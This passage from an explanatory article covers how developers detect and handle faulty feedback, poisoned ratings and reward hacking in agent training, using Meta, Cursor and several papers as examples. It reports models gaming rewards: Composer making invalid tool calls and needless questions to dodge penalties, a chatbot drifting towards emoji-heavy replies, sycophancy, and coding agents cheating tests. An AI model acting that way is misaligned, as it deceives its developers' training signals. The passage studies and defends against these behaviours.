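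The researchers then applied the method to real labels from Anthropic's dataset. Human reviewers examined the 100 records with the most harmful influence scores and 100 random ones.

| Reviewers' verdict | Highest influence scores | Random records |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong | 47 | 13 |
| Label correct | 38 | 69 |
| Answers equally good | 15 | 18 |

The method made reviewers more than three times as productive, but more than a third of the feedback it flagged most strongly was actually fine. Its success also depends on the validation set. As few as 50 examples were enough if they resembled the training data, but with examples from another dataset, the 80% fell to 62%. A validation set of concise answers exposes a bias towards length but not one towards insecure code, so developers need to suspect a fault before they can assemble the examples that reveal it.

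### Comparing signals: Meta's twelfth version

Two measures of the same agent can start to disagree even if no individual record looks suspicious. This happened with the twelfth version of the social chatbot that Nie and colleagues describe. Before each release, a reward model compared the new and old versions' replies to the same prompts. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the model rated the new version's reply better, and 50% means no change. The team calculated one win rate for conversations with ordinary users and another for internal conversations with annotators and specialists.

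Successful versions usually had win rates between 50% and 65%. The twelfth version's win rate rose to 70.7% on user traffic, the largest improvement yet, but fell to 43.7% on internal traffic, which meant it was worse than its predecessor there. A figure caption in the report instead describes these numbers as the results of two reward models, one trained on each kind of traffic.

A seven-day A/B test supported the pessimistic measure. Engagement breadth, which reflects how many days users were active, rose by only 0.05%. Engagement depth, the amount of activity among active users, fell by 2.9%. The eleventh version had raised breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%. Emoji use also peaked in the eleventh and twelfth versions. The team concluded that training had pushed the chatbot towards replies to which the reward model for user traffic gave high but unreliable scores.

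It now treats a large gap between the two win rates as a warning, keeps both below 65%, and aims for about 60%. Versions 13 to 15 followed these rules, and engagement rose again. For version 14, engagement breadth rose by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%.

Nie and colleagues based the ceiling on experience, but simple algebra shows why a very high win rate is suspicious. Suppose that the reward model picks the better of two replies with probability a, and that the new version's reply is better in a share w of cases. The win rate is then

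a·w + (1 − a)(1 − w)

If the reward model's accuracy, a, is 0.65, a new version that is always better wins only 65% of comparisons. A higher win rate suggests that the policy is scoring well for reasons other than quality. The example is realistic, since Meta's successive reward models matched annotators on 57% to 65% of pairs from live test chats and 65% to 75% of pairs from finished conversations. The argument is rough, because annotators' own mistakes lower these figures and large differences in quality are easier to judge. The win-rate ceiling is based on eight public releases and one clear failure, so another developer would need to find their own.

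Developers of a coding agent could compare the share of edits that users keep with the share that pass tests not used in training. If users keep a larger share of edits while a smaller share pass the tests, the agent may be learning to make faults harder to notice. But two signals can be wrong at the same time, as user ratings and A/B tests probably were for the sycophantic GPT-4o.

### Tracking the agent over time

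Exploitation is visible in the agent's behaviour because training makes the rewarded habit more common. Nie and colleagues keep a list of style features, such as the number of emojis or whether a reply contains a phrase like "I feel like". They count each feature in preferred and rejected replies to see what the scores favour, and they count it in the model's own replies after every stage of training. These checks found "OMG" in 4.14% of replies and "mind blown" in 3.2%.

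Tracking can catch a habit while it is still uncommon. In the earlier example, a trick starts in one output in 1,000, and its odds rise by half at every update. A sample of 1,000 outputs would contain about one case at first, 8 after five updates and 55 after ten, which takes about two days at one update every five hours. A developer who counts the trick would see the increase, but developers can only count tricks they have thought of. Broad measures such as length, the number of tool calls, or the share of edits that touch test files can help detect others, though these measures also change for good reasons.

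The reward model also needs tracking. When Meta's team tested one on pairs collected after its training, it agreed with annotators only 55% to 60% of the time for finished conversations and 50% to 55% for live test chats. One model agreed with annotators on 54.6% of the newest live pairs, and its successor, trained on data from that batch, agreed on 66.9%.

The best evidence of bad feedback comes from trusted checks on a random sample of the agent's current outputs. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false positives and false negatives separately on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training. In one run they review, the policy was rewarded for answers that matched its own most common answer. Over about 260 steps, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48%, while the average reward kept rising. In another, a weak judge graded medical answers against a list of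 criteria, and the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65%.

If trusted checks find no fault in a random sample of 300 rewarded outputs, the true fault rate is probably below 1%. But developers would need about 7,500 checks for a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects one output in 2,500. They therefore add targeted checks, and the choice of target can introduce bias. When Meta's team selected prompts with low average reward scores, role-play and romantic conversations were overrepresented fourfold because long conversations scored lower regardless of quality. The team switched to prompts where the scores of several replies varied widely.

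Language models can help search for exploits. In one benchmark that Gupta and Joshi cite, a detector looked for planted cheating by coding agents. Its score rose from 0.45 to 0.63, where 1 is perfect, when it compared ten attempts at a time instead of judging each one separately. On cheats that the benchmark classed as semantic, scores stayed between 0 and 0.4.

### Why most alarms can be false

When poisoned ratings are rare, even a detector with low error rates can be wrong about nearly everything it flags. Suppose 1,000 of a million ratings are poisoned, and a detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones. It would flag 950 poisoned ratings and 19,980 honest ones, so about 95% of the ratings it flags would be honest.

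| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
| Total | 20,930 | 979,070 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 20,930 flags, or 4.5%, are right. Honest ratings are so much more numerous that 2% of them far outweigh 95% of the poisoned ones. In general, the share of flags that are right is

π·t / (π·t + (1 − π)·f)

where π is the share of bad records, t the share of these that the detector catches, and f the share of good records that it wrongly flags. For half of the flags to be right in this example, f would have to fall from 2% to less than 0.1%.

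If 13% of labels were wrong, as in the random sample from Anthropic's dataset, 88% of the same detector's flags would be right. A test on data with many planted errors can therefore make a detector look far more precise than it will be against a rare attack.

A second detector can help if it relies on different evidence. Suppose it has the same error rates and examines only the 20,930 flagged ratings. If its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, it flags about 903 poisoned ratings and 400 honest ones, so 69% of its flags are correct. If both detectors flag ratings that differ from the majority, they will wrongly flag many of the same honest users, and the improvement will be much smaller.

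False alarms are also unevenly distributed. Suppose that specialists supply 10,000 of the million ratings and that the detector wrongly flags half of them. The average false-alarm rate can still be 2%, but a quarter of all false alarms are then on just 1% of the ratings, which may be the ones the agent could learn the most from.

### When disagreement is not an error

Most of these methods treat unusual feedback as noise, so minority preferences and rare expertise look like noise too. For example, if only one company in the data writes the month first in dates, its programmers' complaints about date functions will have high losses, few matching records and little support from a committee of reward models.

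Voting can make bad feedback harder to detect when most raters miss the same flaw. If a security engineer rejects a patch with a subtle hole, and each of nine ordinary programmers has a 20% chance of noticing it, a majority of the nine will notice it only about 2% of the time. The Dawid–Skene model would count most of these rejections as mistakes and give the engineer's later ratings less weight. Adding more ordinary programmers would make the majority even less likely to find the hole.

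Annotators sometimes disagree without either being mistaken. Pan and colleagues illustrate label noise with two suitable replies to a user, one offering practical help and the other empathy and reassurance. They treat the practical reply as the true preference, so an annotator who values empathy more counts as a source of error. But they also say that neither quality is always more important. Calling one choice "true" therefore means deciding whom the agent should serve, and a detector trained on that decision will flag feedback from annotators who choose differently.

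A developer can separate these cases by collecting evidence beyond the rating itself. The table shows what to expect from each.

| Evidence | Careless slip | Consistent mistake | Minority preference | Rare expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same person judges the case again later | Often changes the verdict | Repeats it | Repeats it | Repeats it |
| People who independently agree | No clear group | Others with the same false belief | Others with similar needs | Other specialists |
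| Other raters hear the reason | There is none | They can refute it | They understand it but keep their own view | Many change their minds |
| A factual test of the output | Contradicts the verdict | Contradicts the verdict | Does not settle the matter | Supports the verdict |

Asking the person for their verdict again takes little effort, but it identifies only careless slips. The reason for the verdict is usually more informative because the developer can use it to decide what to test. If the comment is "our invoices put the month first", for example, they can run the function on an invoice, which they wouldn't know to do if it were only "this is bad". Developers often cannot classify a thumbs-down that has no comment, and it isn't wrong just because it is rare.

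Attackers can imitate a small group of genuine users. Forty accounts that praise the same obscure package may belong to one person or to forty people in a small field who use it. The ratings could be identical either way, but the developer can check whether the accounts have separate histories and inspect what the package does when it runs.

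## What to do with suspect feedback

Deleting suspicious records is riskier when training an agent than in pretraining, because the agent's behaviour can change in response to the filter. Web pages don't, so deletion is fairly safe in pretraining. Cursor has described two cases in which Composer learned to act in ways that earned no score at all.

### How discarding became a reward

At first, Jackson and colleagues discarded every training example in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because an invalid call never led to a negative reward.

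Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose that success earns +1, failure earns −1, and the agent has a 20% chance of success. An honest attempt then averages

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

Discarding a record has the same effect on the update as scoring it 0. If success scores 1, failure scores −1, and the chance of success is p, an attempt averages 2p − 1, which is below zero whenever p is less than a half. On those tasks, training makes attempts less likely and broken calls, whose records are discarded, more likely. The agent therefore avoids hard tasks and keeps attempting easy ones.

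| Treatment of a broken call | Its effective score | Average for an attempt | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard it | 0 | −0.6 | The broken call |
| Record −1 at a fifth of the usual weight | −0.2 | −0.6 | The broken call |
| Record −1 at full weight | −1 | −0.6 | The attempt |

Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls as negative examples. An attempt with any chance of success p above zero then scores better than a broken call, though only by 2p. The middle row of the table shows that the compromise of giving suspect records less weight doesn't help if the agent can make its own failures look suspect.

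In the second case, the reward depended partly on the edits Composer made. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Cursor does want questions when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a change to the reward, the editing rate would have fallen steeply. The team noticed the problem through monitoring and made that change.

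A flat −1 would be wrong here because some questions are useful. The developer could instead give a question the score of the finished task. If asking about the date format raises the chance of a correct repair from 20% to 70%, the question averages +0.4, compared with −0.6 for guessing. A pointless question averages the same −0.6 as guessing, so the developer might add a small penalty for taking the user's time.

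Developers sometimes intend a score of zero for doing nothing. For example, the simple reward Jackson and colleagues describe for Tab gives 0 for silence so that the model will hold back weak suggestions.

### When dropping is safe

Researchers have studied the effects of discarding most closely with truncated responses, which reach a length limit before they give an answer. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open reasoning models, splits the accuracy for a prompt into two factors:

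overall accuracy = share of responses completed × accuracy of completed responses

If training ignores truncated responses, only the second factor affects the reward. The same applies to any discarded record. Suppose an agent gets equal numbers of easy and hard tasks and succeeds on 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, for an overall rate of 60%. If it learns to get every hard task's record discarded, a progress chart that leaves out discarded records would show success rising to 90%, while overall success falls to 45%.

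The Skywork team tested three treatments on a 7-billion-parameter model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens.

| Truncated responses | Share truncated | Overall accuracy in training | Accuracy of completed responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | Fell | Rose | Fell sharply at first |
| Cause no update, but count in the group's mean | Fell | Rose | Fell sharply at first |
| Left out entirely | Rose | Fell | Rose |

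The group's mean explains the difference between the last two rows. Suppose one of four responses is correct, two are wrong and one is truncated. If the truncated response counts as a 0, the mean is 0.25, and the other three score 0.75, −0.25 and −0.25 relative to it. These scores add up to 0.25, so training favours finishing the response. If the mean leaves out the truncated response, the three scores add up to zero, and nothing in the reward discourages truncation.

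The team therefore counted truncated responses as failures. The first stage of training one of its models cut the average response from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 without reducing accuracy on a mathematics competition. In later stages, which had a higher length limit, responses grew longer again and accuracy improved.

Masking truncated attempts, which means ignoring them in training, has had mixed results. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open reinforcement learning system, found that it made training more stable and improved results, because penalties had punished sound reasoning for being long. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), which trains agents on scientific software, a run without masking peaked and then collapsed. But in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' report, masking removed most of each batch. This left too few attempts in each group to show any differences in reward, and learning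 stalled. Raising the length limit solved the problem.

These results are easier to reconcile if truncation has more than one cause. A good response cut off by a tight limit is a false negative, whereas a response that repeats itself endlessly is a real failure. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) tested a selective mask for coding models. The mask ignored a truncated response only if it was not incorrect and did not repeat itself. This gave better final performance than ignoring all truncated responses or none. Ignoring more truncated responses also made outputs grow faster towards the limit, as expected from the incentive.

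*When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, gives a formal condition for safe removal. A developer can leave out part of an update if

E[removed part | everything kept] = 0

The average update then stays the same and does not become noisier. A group in which every response gets the same reward meets this condition, because all its advantages are zero. Skywork removes such groups, since they could still disturb training through other terms in the loss.

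For live feedback, a simpler test is whether the chance of losing a record is independent of what the agent did and of the score it would have received. A server fault that loses 5% of records at random makes the average update 5% smaller but does not change its direction. If the loss depends only on the task, no action gains an advantage, though the agent gets less practice on the affected tasks. Deleting ratings from a script that runs fake accounts nearly passes, because the agent cannot turn real users into fake ones. Deleting sessions that crashed, or that a judge found unclear, fails because the agent can cause both. Developers can track how often each kind of action leads to a deleted record. If the rate climbs from one version to the next, the agent may be learning to trigger the filter.

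### Keeping, weighting or relabelling

When the agent cannot influence whether a record looks suspect, the best treatment depends on how likely the score is to be wrong. Suppose scores are +1 or −1, and a recorded score s is wrong with probability q. The average true score is then

(1 − q) · s + q · (−s) = (1 − 2q) · s

A record whose score has a 10% chance of being wrong deserves 80% of its usual weight. At 50%, the score carries no information, so the developer can drop the record. At 90%, the developer should reverse the score and give it 80% weight. Reversing a score that is more likely right than wrong adds errors. Corrections for known error rates use similar logic but apply one rate to a whole class of records.

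This rule can fail against coordinated attacks. In the earlier example of rare poisoning, only 4.5% of flagged ratings were poisoned, so the formula would leave each flagged rating with 91% of its weight. That is reasonable for the honest majority, but 950 false ratings that all promote one package could still succeed. The developer would do better to look for what the flagged ratings have in common and test the package itself.

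*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for using a weak signal as a weight instead of a filter. In the study, each model trains on mathematics questions without reference answers. It answers each question 64 times, the most common answer becomes the reference, and responses that match it earn the reward. If the most common answer is wrong, training reinforces the mistake.

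To reduce this risk, a second model writes a short program to recompute the answer. A response that the program confirms gets several votes, for example five, and every other response keeps one. This verifier performed poorly in the test with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. It was right about 73% of the time, it approved 51.5% of the correct responses, and only a quarter of the responses it approved were correct. These figures imply that it also approved about 24% of the wrong responses, so J was only about 0.28, though still informative.

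Weighted voting beat ordinary voting in all 15 comparisons (five models on three benchmarks). On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. Many of the other gains were smaller than the variation between evaluations, so the consistency across comparisons is more convincing than any single result. Using the same verifier as a hard filter, which counts only approved responses, made results worse.

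The filter can fail because it counts only the responses that the verifier confirms. Suppose 30 responses give the right answer but the verifier's program crashes on all of them, and the verifier wrongly confirms three of the four responses that give a certain wrong answer. The filter picks the wrong answer by three votes to none. If each confirmed response counted as five votes and each unconfirmed response as one, the right answer would win by 30 to 16.

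Weighting does not help when the verifier is uninformative. When Liao and colleagues used a model with half a billion parameters as the verifier, a small model's average accuracy was 14.3%, compared with 15.7% under ordinary voting. The verifier often copied the response's answer into a program that printed it. Their method does avoid the problem Cursor had, because the weights affect only the choice of reference, and every response that enters training gets a score whether or not it passed verification.

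Relabelling takes more work than weighting but can repair errors that weighting cannot. Gupta and Joshi report that rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked for persistently wrong reference answers. They also cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% turned out to be correct, so rejected responses can be a good place to look for labelling errors. But rechecking only those responses misses false positives, which are incorrect responses that were accepted.

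Which labels are checked can matter as much as how many. In one study in the review, models learned from their own majority answers, and researchers obtained correct labels for 20% of the problems. This prevented a collapse when they targeted specific problems, but not when they chose problems at random. Some errors may not be worth fixing. When the Skywork team added hard problems whose reference answers might be wrong, progress was slightly slower at first, but the difference was negligible over the first 900 steps.

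### Using a signal only to choose

A signal that is too easy to exploit as a direct reward can still help choose training examples. Nie and colleagues used their predictions of users' reactions this way. Their system writes several replies to a real user's message and scores them with the main reward model, using the predictions as additional scores. The highest-scoring reply becomes a fine-tuning example if its score passes a threshold.

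Picking the best of k replies limits how quickly an exploit can spread, because a reply can be chosen at most k times as often as the model writes it. If one reply in 1,000 contains a trick that the score favours, at most 1% of the choices from groups of ten will contain it. But the limit applies to each round, so three rounds could be enough for most of the chosen replies to contain the trick. The predictions were also an imperfect way to rank versions. They rose from version 7 to version 12 of Meta's chatbot, even though version 12 reduced the activity of engaged users.

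In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) use the reward model's scores to select outputs during reinforcement learning. They found that their reward model was more reliable at high and low scores than at middling ones. Their method, PF-PPO, samples several responses per prompt from the policy and trains on a selection of them. "Best and random" gives half the weight to the top-scoring response and shares the rest among the others, while "best and worst" splits the weight between the highest- and lowest-scoring responses.

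The table shows the share of programming problems that the trained models solved. It also shows R², which measures how well the reward predicted actual correctness in the selected responses before this training.

| Responses used | R² | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.886 | 80.2% | 75.0% | 29.8% |
| Best only | 0.454 | 75.8% | 71.7% | 16.8% |
| Best and random | 0.922 | 82.9% | 75.9% | 33.0% |
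| Best and worst | 0.952 | 82.4% | 76.2% | 30.4% |

Training on only the best responses worked much worse than training on all of them. Zhang and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning also needs bad examples for contrast. Dropping middling responses is less risky because their advantages are often close to zero.

The two better selections brought modest gains: the largest improvements over using all responses amount to four or five problems, since HumanEval has 164 problems and LeetCode 160. The researchers also reported each method's best checkpoint on each benchmark. In a wider test, the method improved logic and language tasks by about 2 points over standard training but did not improve code tasks. R² lets a developer compare selection rules before doing a full training run, but it requires trusted scores and did not rank the rules perfectly. Once a policy has found an exploit,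 the highest-scoring responses may be the least trustworthy.

Selecting prompts by score can distort training as well, as Meta's team found when choosing prompts with low average scores over-represented role-play and romance fourfold. The underlying cause is how a reward model learns from comparisons. Its loss depends only on the difference between two replies to the same prompt:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

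Adding 5 to the score of every reply to one prompt does not change this loss, so average scores are not comparable across prompts.

The team later selected prompts by the variance of their scores, which does not change when a constant is added to every score. Variance is a better measure of difficulty, but selecting by it may also pick prompts on which the reward model is erratic. Controlling the mix of conversations is a more direct safeguard. Meta's data pipeline limits any one character to 3% of conversations and can match the proportions of different uses to those in real traffic.

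### Limits on optimisation

Some errors will get past every filter, so developers also limit how far the policy can change to raise the observed reward. The most common limit is the KL penalty, whose effect depends heavily on how common an exploit is at the start. Suppose an exploit earns 1, everything else earns 0, and the penalty's strength β is 0.1. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the exploit by exp(1/0.1), or about 22,000. An exploit that began in one output in a million would reach about 2% of outputs, but one that began in a tenth of outputs would reach nearly all of them. If β were halved, even the rare exploit would reach nearly all outputs.

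The penalty restrains rare good behaviour just as much. Skywork left it out because it held back improvement, especially in later stages. Meta uses it, but with a moving average of the model's earlier versions as the reference model. This limits how much the model changes in each period of training but may allow large changes over many periods.

Another approach, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to Moskovitz and others, is to stop rewarding improvement beyond a certain score. Developers can also combine several reward models pessimistically, for example by using the lowest score. If three models score one reply at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and all score another at 0.6, the first reply has the higher average (0.67), but the second ranks higher by lowest score. Zhang and colleagues cite Coste and others, who found that such ensembles reduce overoptimisation. They work against flaws that affect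 only some of the models, but not against flaws that all of them share. Using the lowest score also penalises good but unusual replies if even one model underrates them.

A quantilising agent chooses at random among options that appear good instead of searching for the best one. Everitt and colleagues show that this can help when options with high true rewards greatly outnumber corrupt ones. Suppose 1,000 sound options are worth between 0.9 and 0.99, and 50 corrupt ones display a reward of 1 but are worth nothing. An agent that picks the option with the highest displayed reward gets nothing. One that picks at random from options displaying at least 0.9 gets a corrupt option less than 5% of the time, and its average true reward is at least 0.857. With 1,000 corrupt options, that minimum would fall to 0.45.

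A language model can do the equivalent by sampling from, say, the highest-scoring tenth of the outputs it would normally write. No output then becomes more than ten times as likely, however large its false reward, whereas under a KL penalty a larger false reward can always cause a larger change. To keep the guarantee over repeated updates, the developer has to measure the top tenth against a fixed starting model, which also limits how much the agent can improve. If a task has only one rare correct solution, choosing at random among high-scoring outputs will often miss it.

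### Controls before and after release

Developers also need ways to stop a bad update from reaching users and to undo one that does.

| Control | What it can deal with | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation before each update | Sudden loss of skill; known faults | Faults without a test; slow decline |
| Release to a few users first | Problems that appear in real use within days | Rare or late harm; faults that users like |
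| Stored versions | Quick return to earlier behaviour | Damage already done; the faulty reward |
| Removal of a bad batch, then retraining | The influence of records known to be bad | Bad records that nobody has identified |

Cursor's five-hour cycle includes an automatic evaluation, while Meta's slower process adds human judgment. Meta's annotators talk to two versions of the model at once. After each turn, the system randomly picks one reply to continue the conversation, so the history does not favour either version. Nie and colleagues keep evaluation conversations separate from training data and watch for suspiciously high win rates. A new model must also pass a review by testers who try to provoke failures.

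Such checks can miss small losses that add up over many updates. With 1,000 test tasks and a success rate near 70%, a difference of less than about 4 percentage points between two versions could easily be chance. If each update loses 0.2 points, every version looks as good as the one before, but updating every five hours for a week would lose almost 7 points. Developers should therefore compare each new version with a fixed older one as well as with its predecessor.

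Meta typically gives a new model to 10% of users for seven days and compares them with another 10% who keep the current model. This comparison exposed the fall in engagement with version 12. A developer that produces a new version every five hours can't hold each one back for a week, because it would have more than 30 newer versions by then. It can test occasional versions this way and use quicker checks for the rest.

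A small release limits how many people a fault reaches, but also makes rare faults harder to see. If a fault affects one session in 10,000, a trial with 50,000 sessions will contain about five cases. An engineer who knows what to look for could find them, but they would barely change the averages. Trials also miss faults that users enjoy, as happened with the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI later had to withdraw.

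Restoring an earlier version of the weights does not repair code the agent has already written. It also leaves the scoring rule in place, so the next round of training can teach the same trick. A developer therefore needs to store the scoring rules, filters and lists of training records with each version of the weights. Otherwise it may be impossible to work out which change caused the fault.

Removing a bad batch is simplest for a reward model, which the developer can retrain on the remaining records. There is some evidence that cleaning the data this way works. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the experiment where models picked up cheating from training examples, selecting those examples by true reward instead of observed reward removed the habit.

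When an agent learns live, a bad batch also affects the batches that follow. If the bad batch is ten days old and the agent updates every five hours, it has since had 48 updates, all based on feedback about versions that the batch had influenced. The developer can go back to the version before the batch and lose ten days of learning, or replay the later feedback with importance weights, which become less reliable as the versions diverge. Correcting the reward and continuing to train keeps more of the progress, but the bad habit may persist, as trigger words did when researchers introduced a perfect verifier.

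Deleting the batch can also repeat Cursor's original mistake. If the records are bad because the agent exploited a scoring rule, deleting them removes the false reward but does not penalise the behaviour. When the correct scores are known and the records come from a recent version of the agent, rescoring them and keeping them as negative examples is better.
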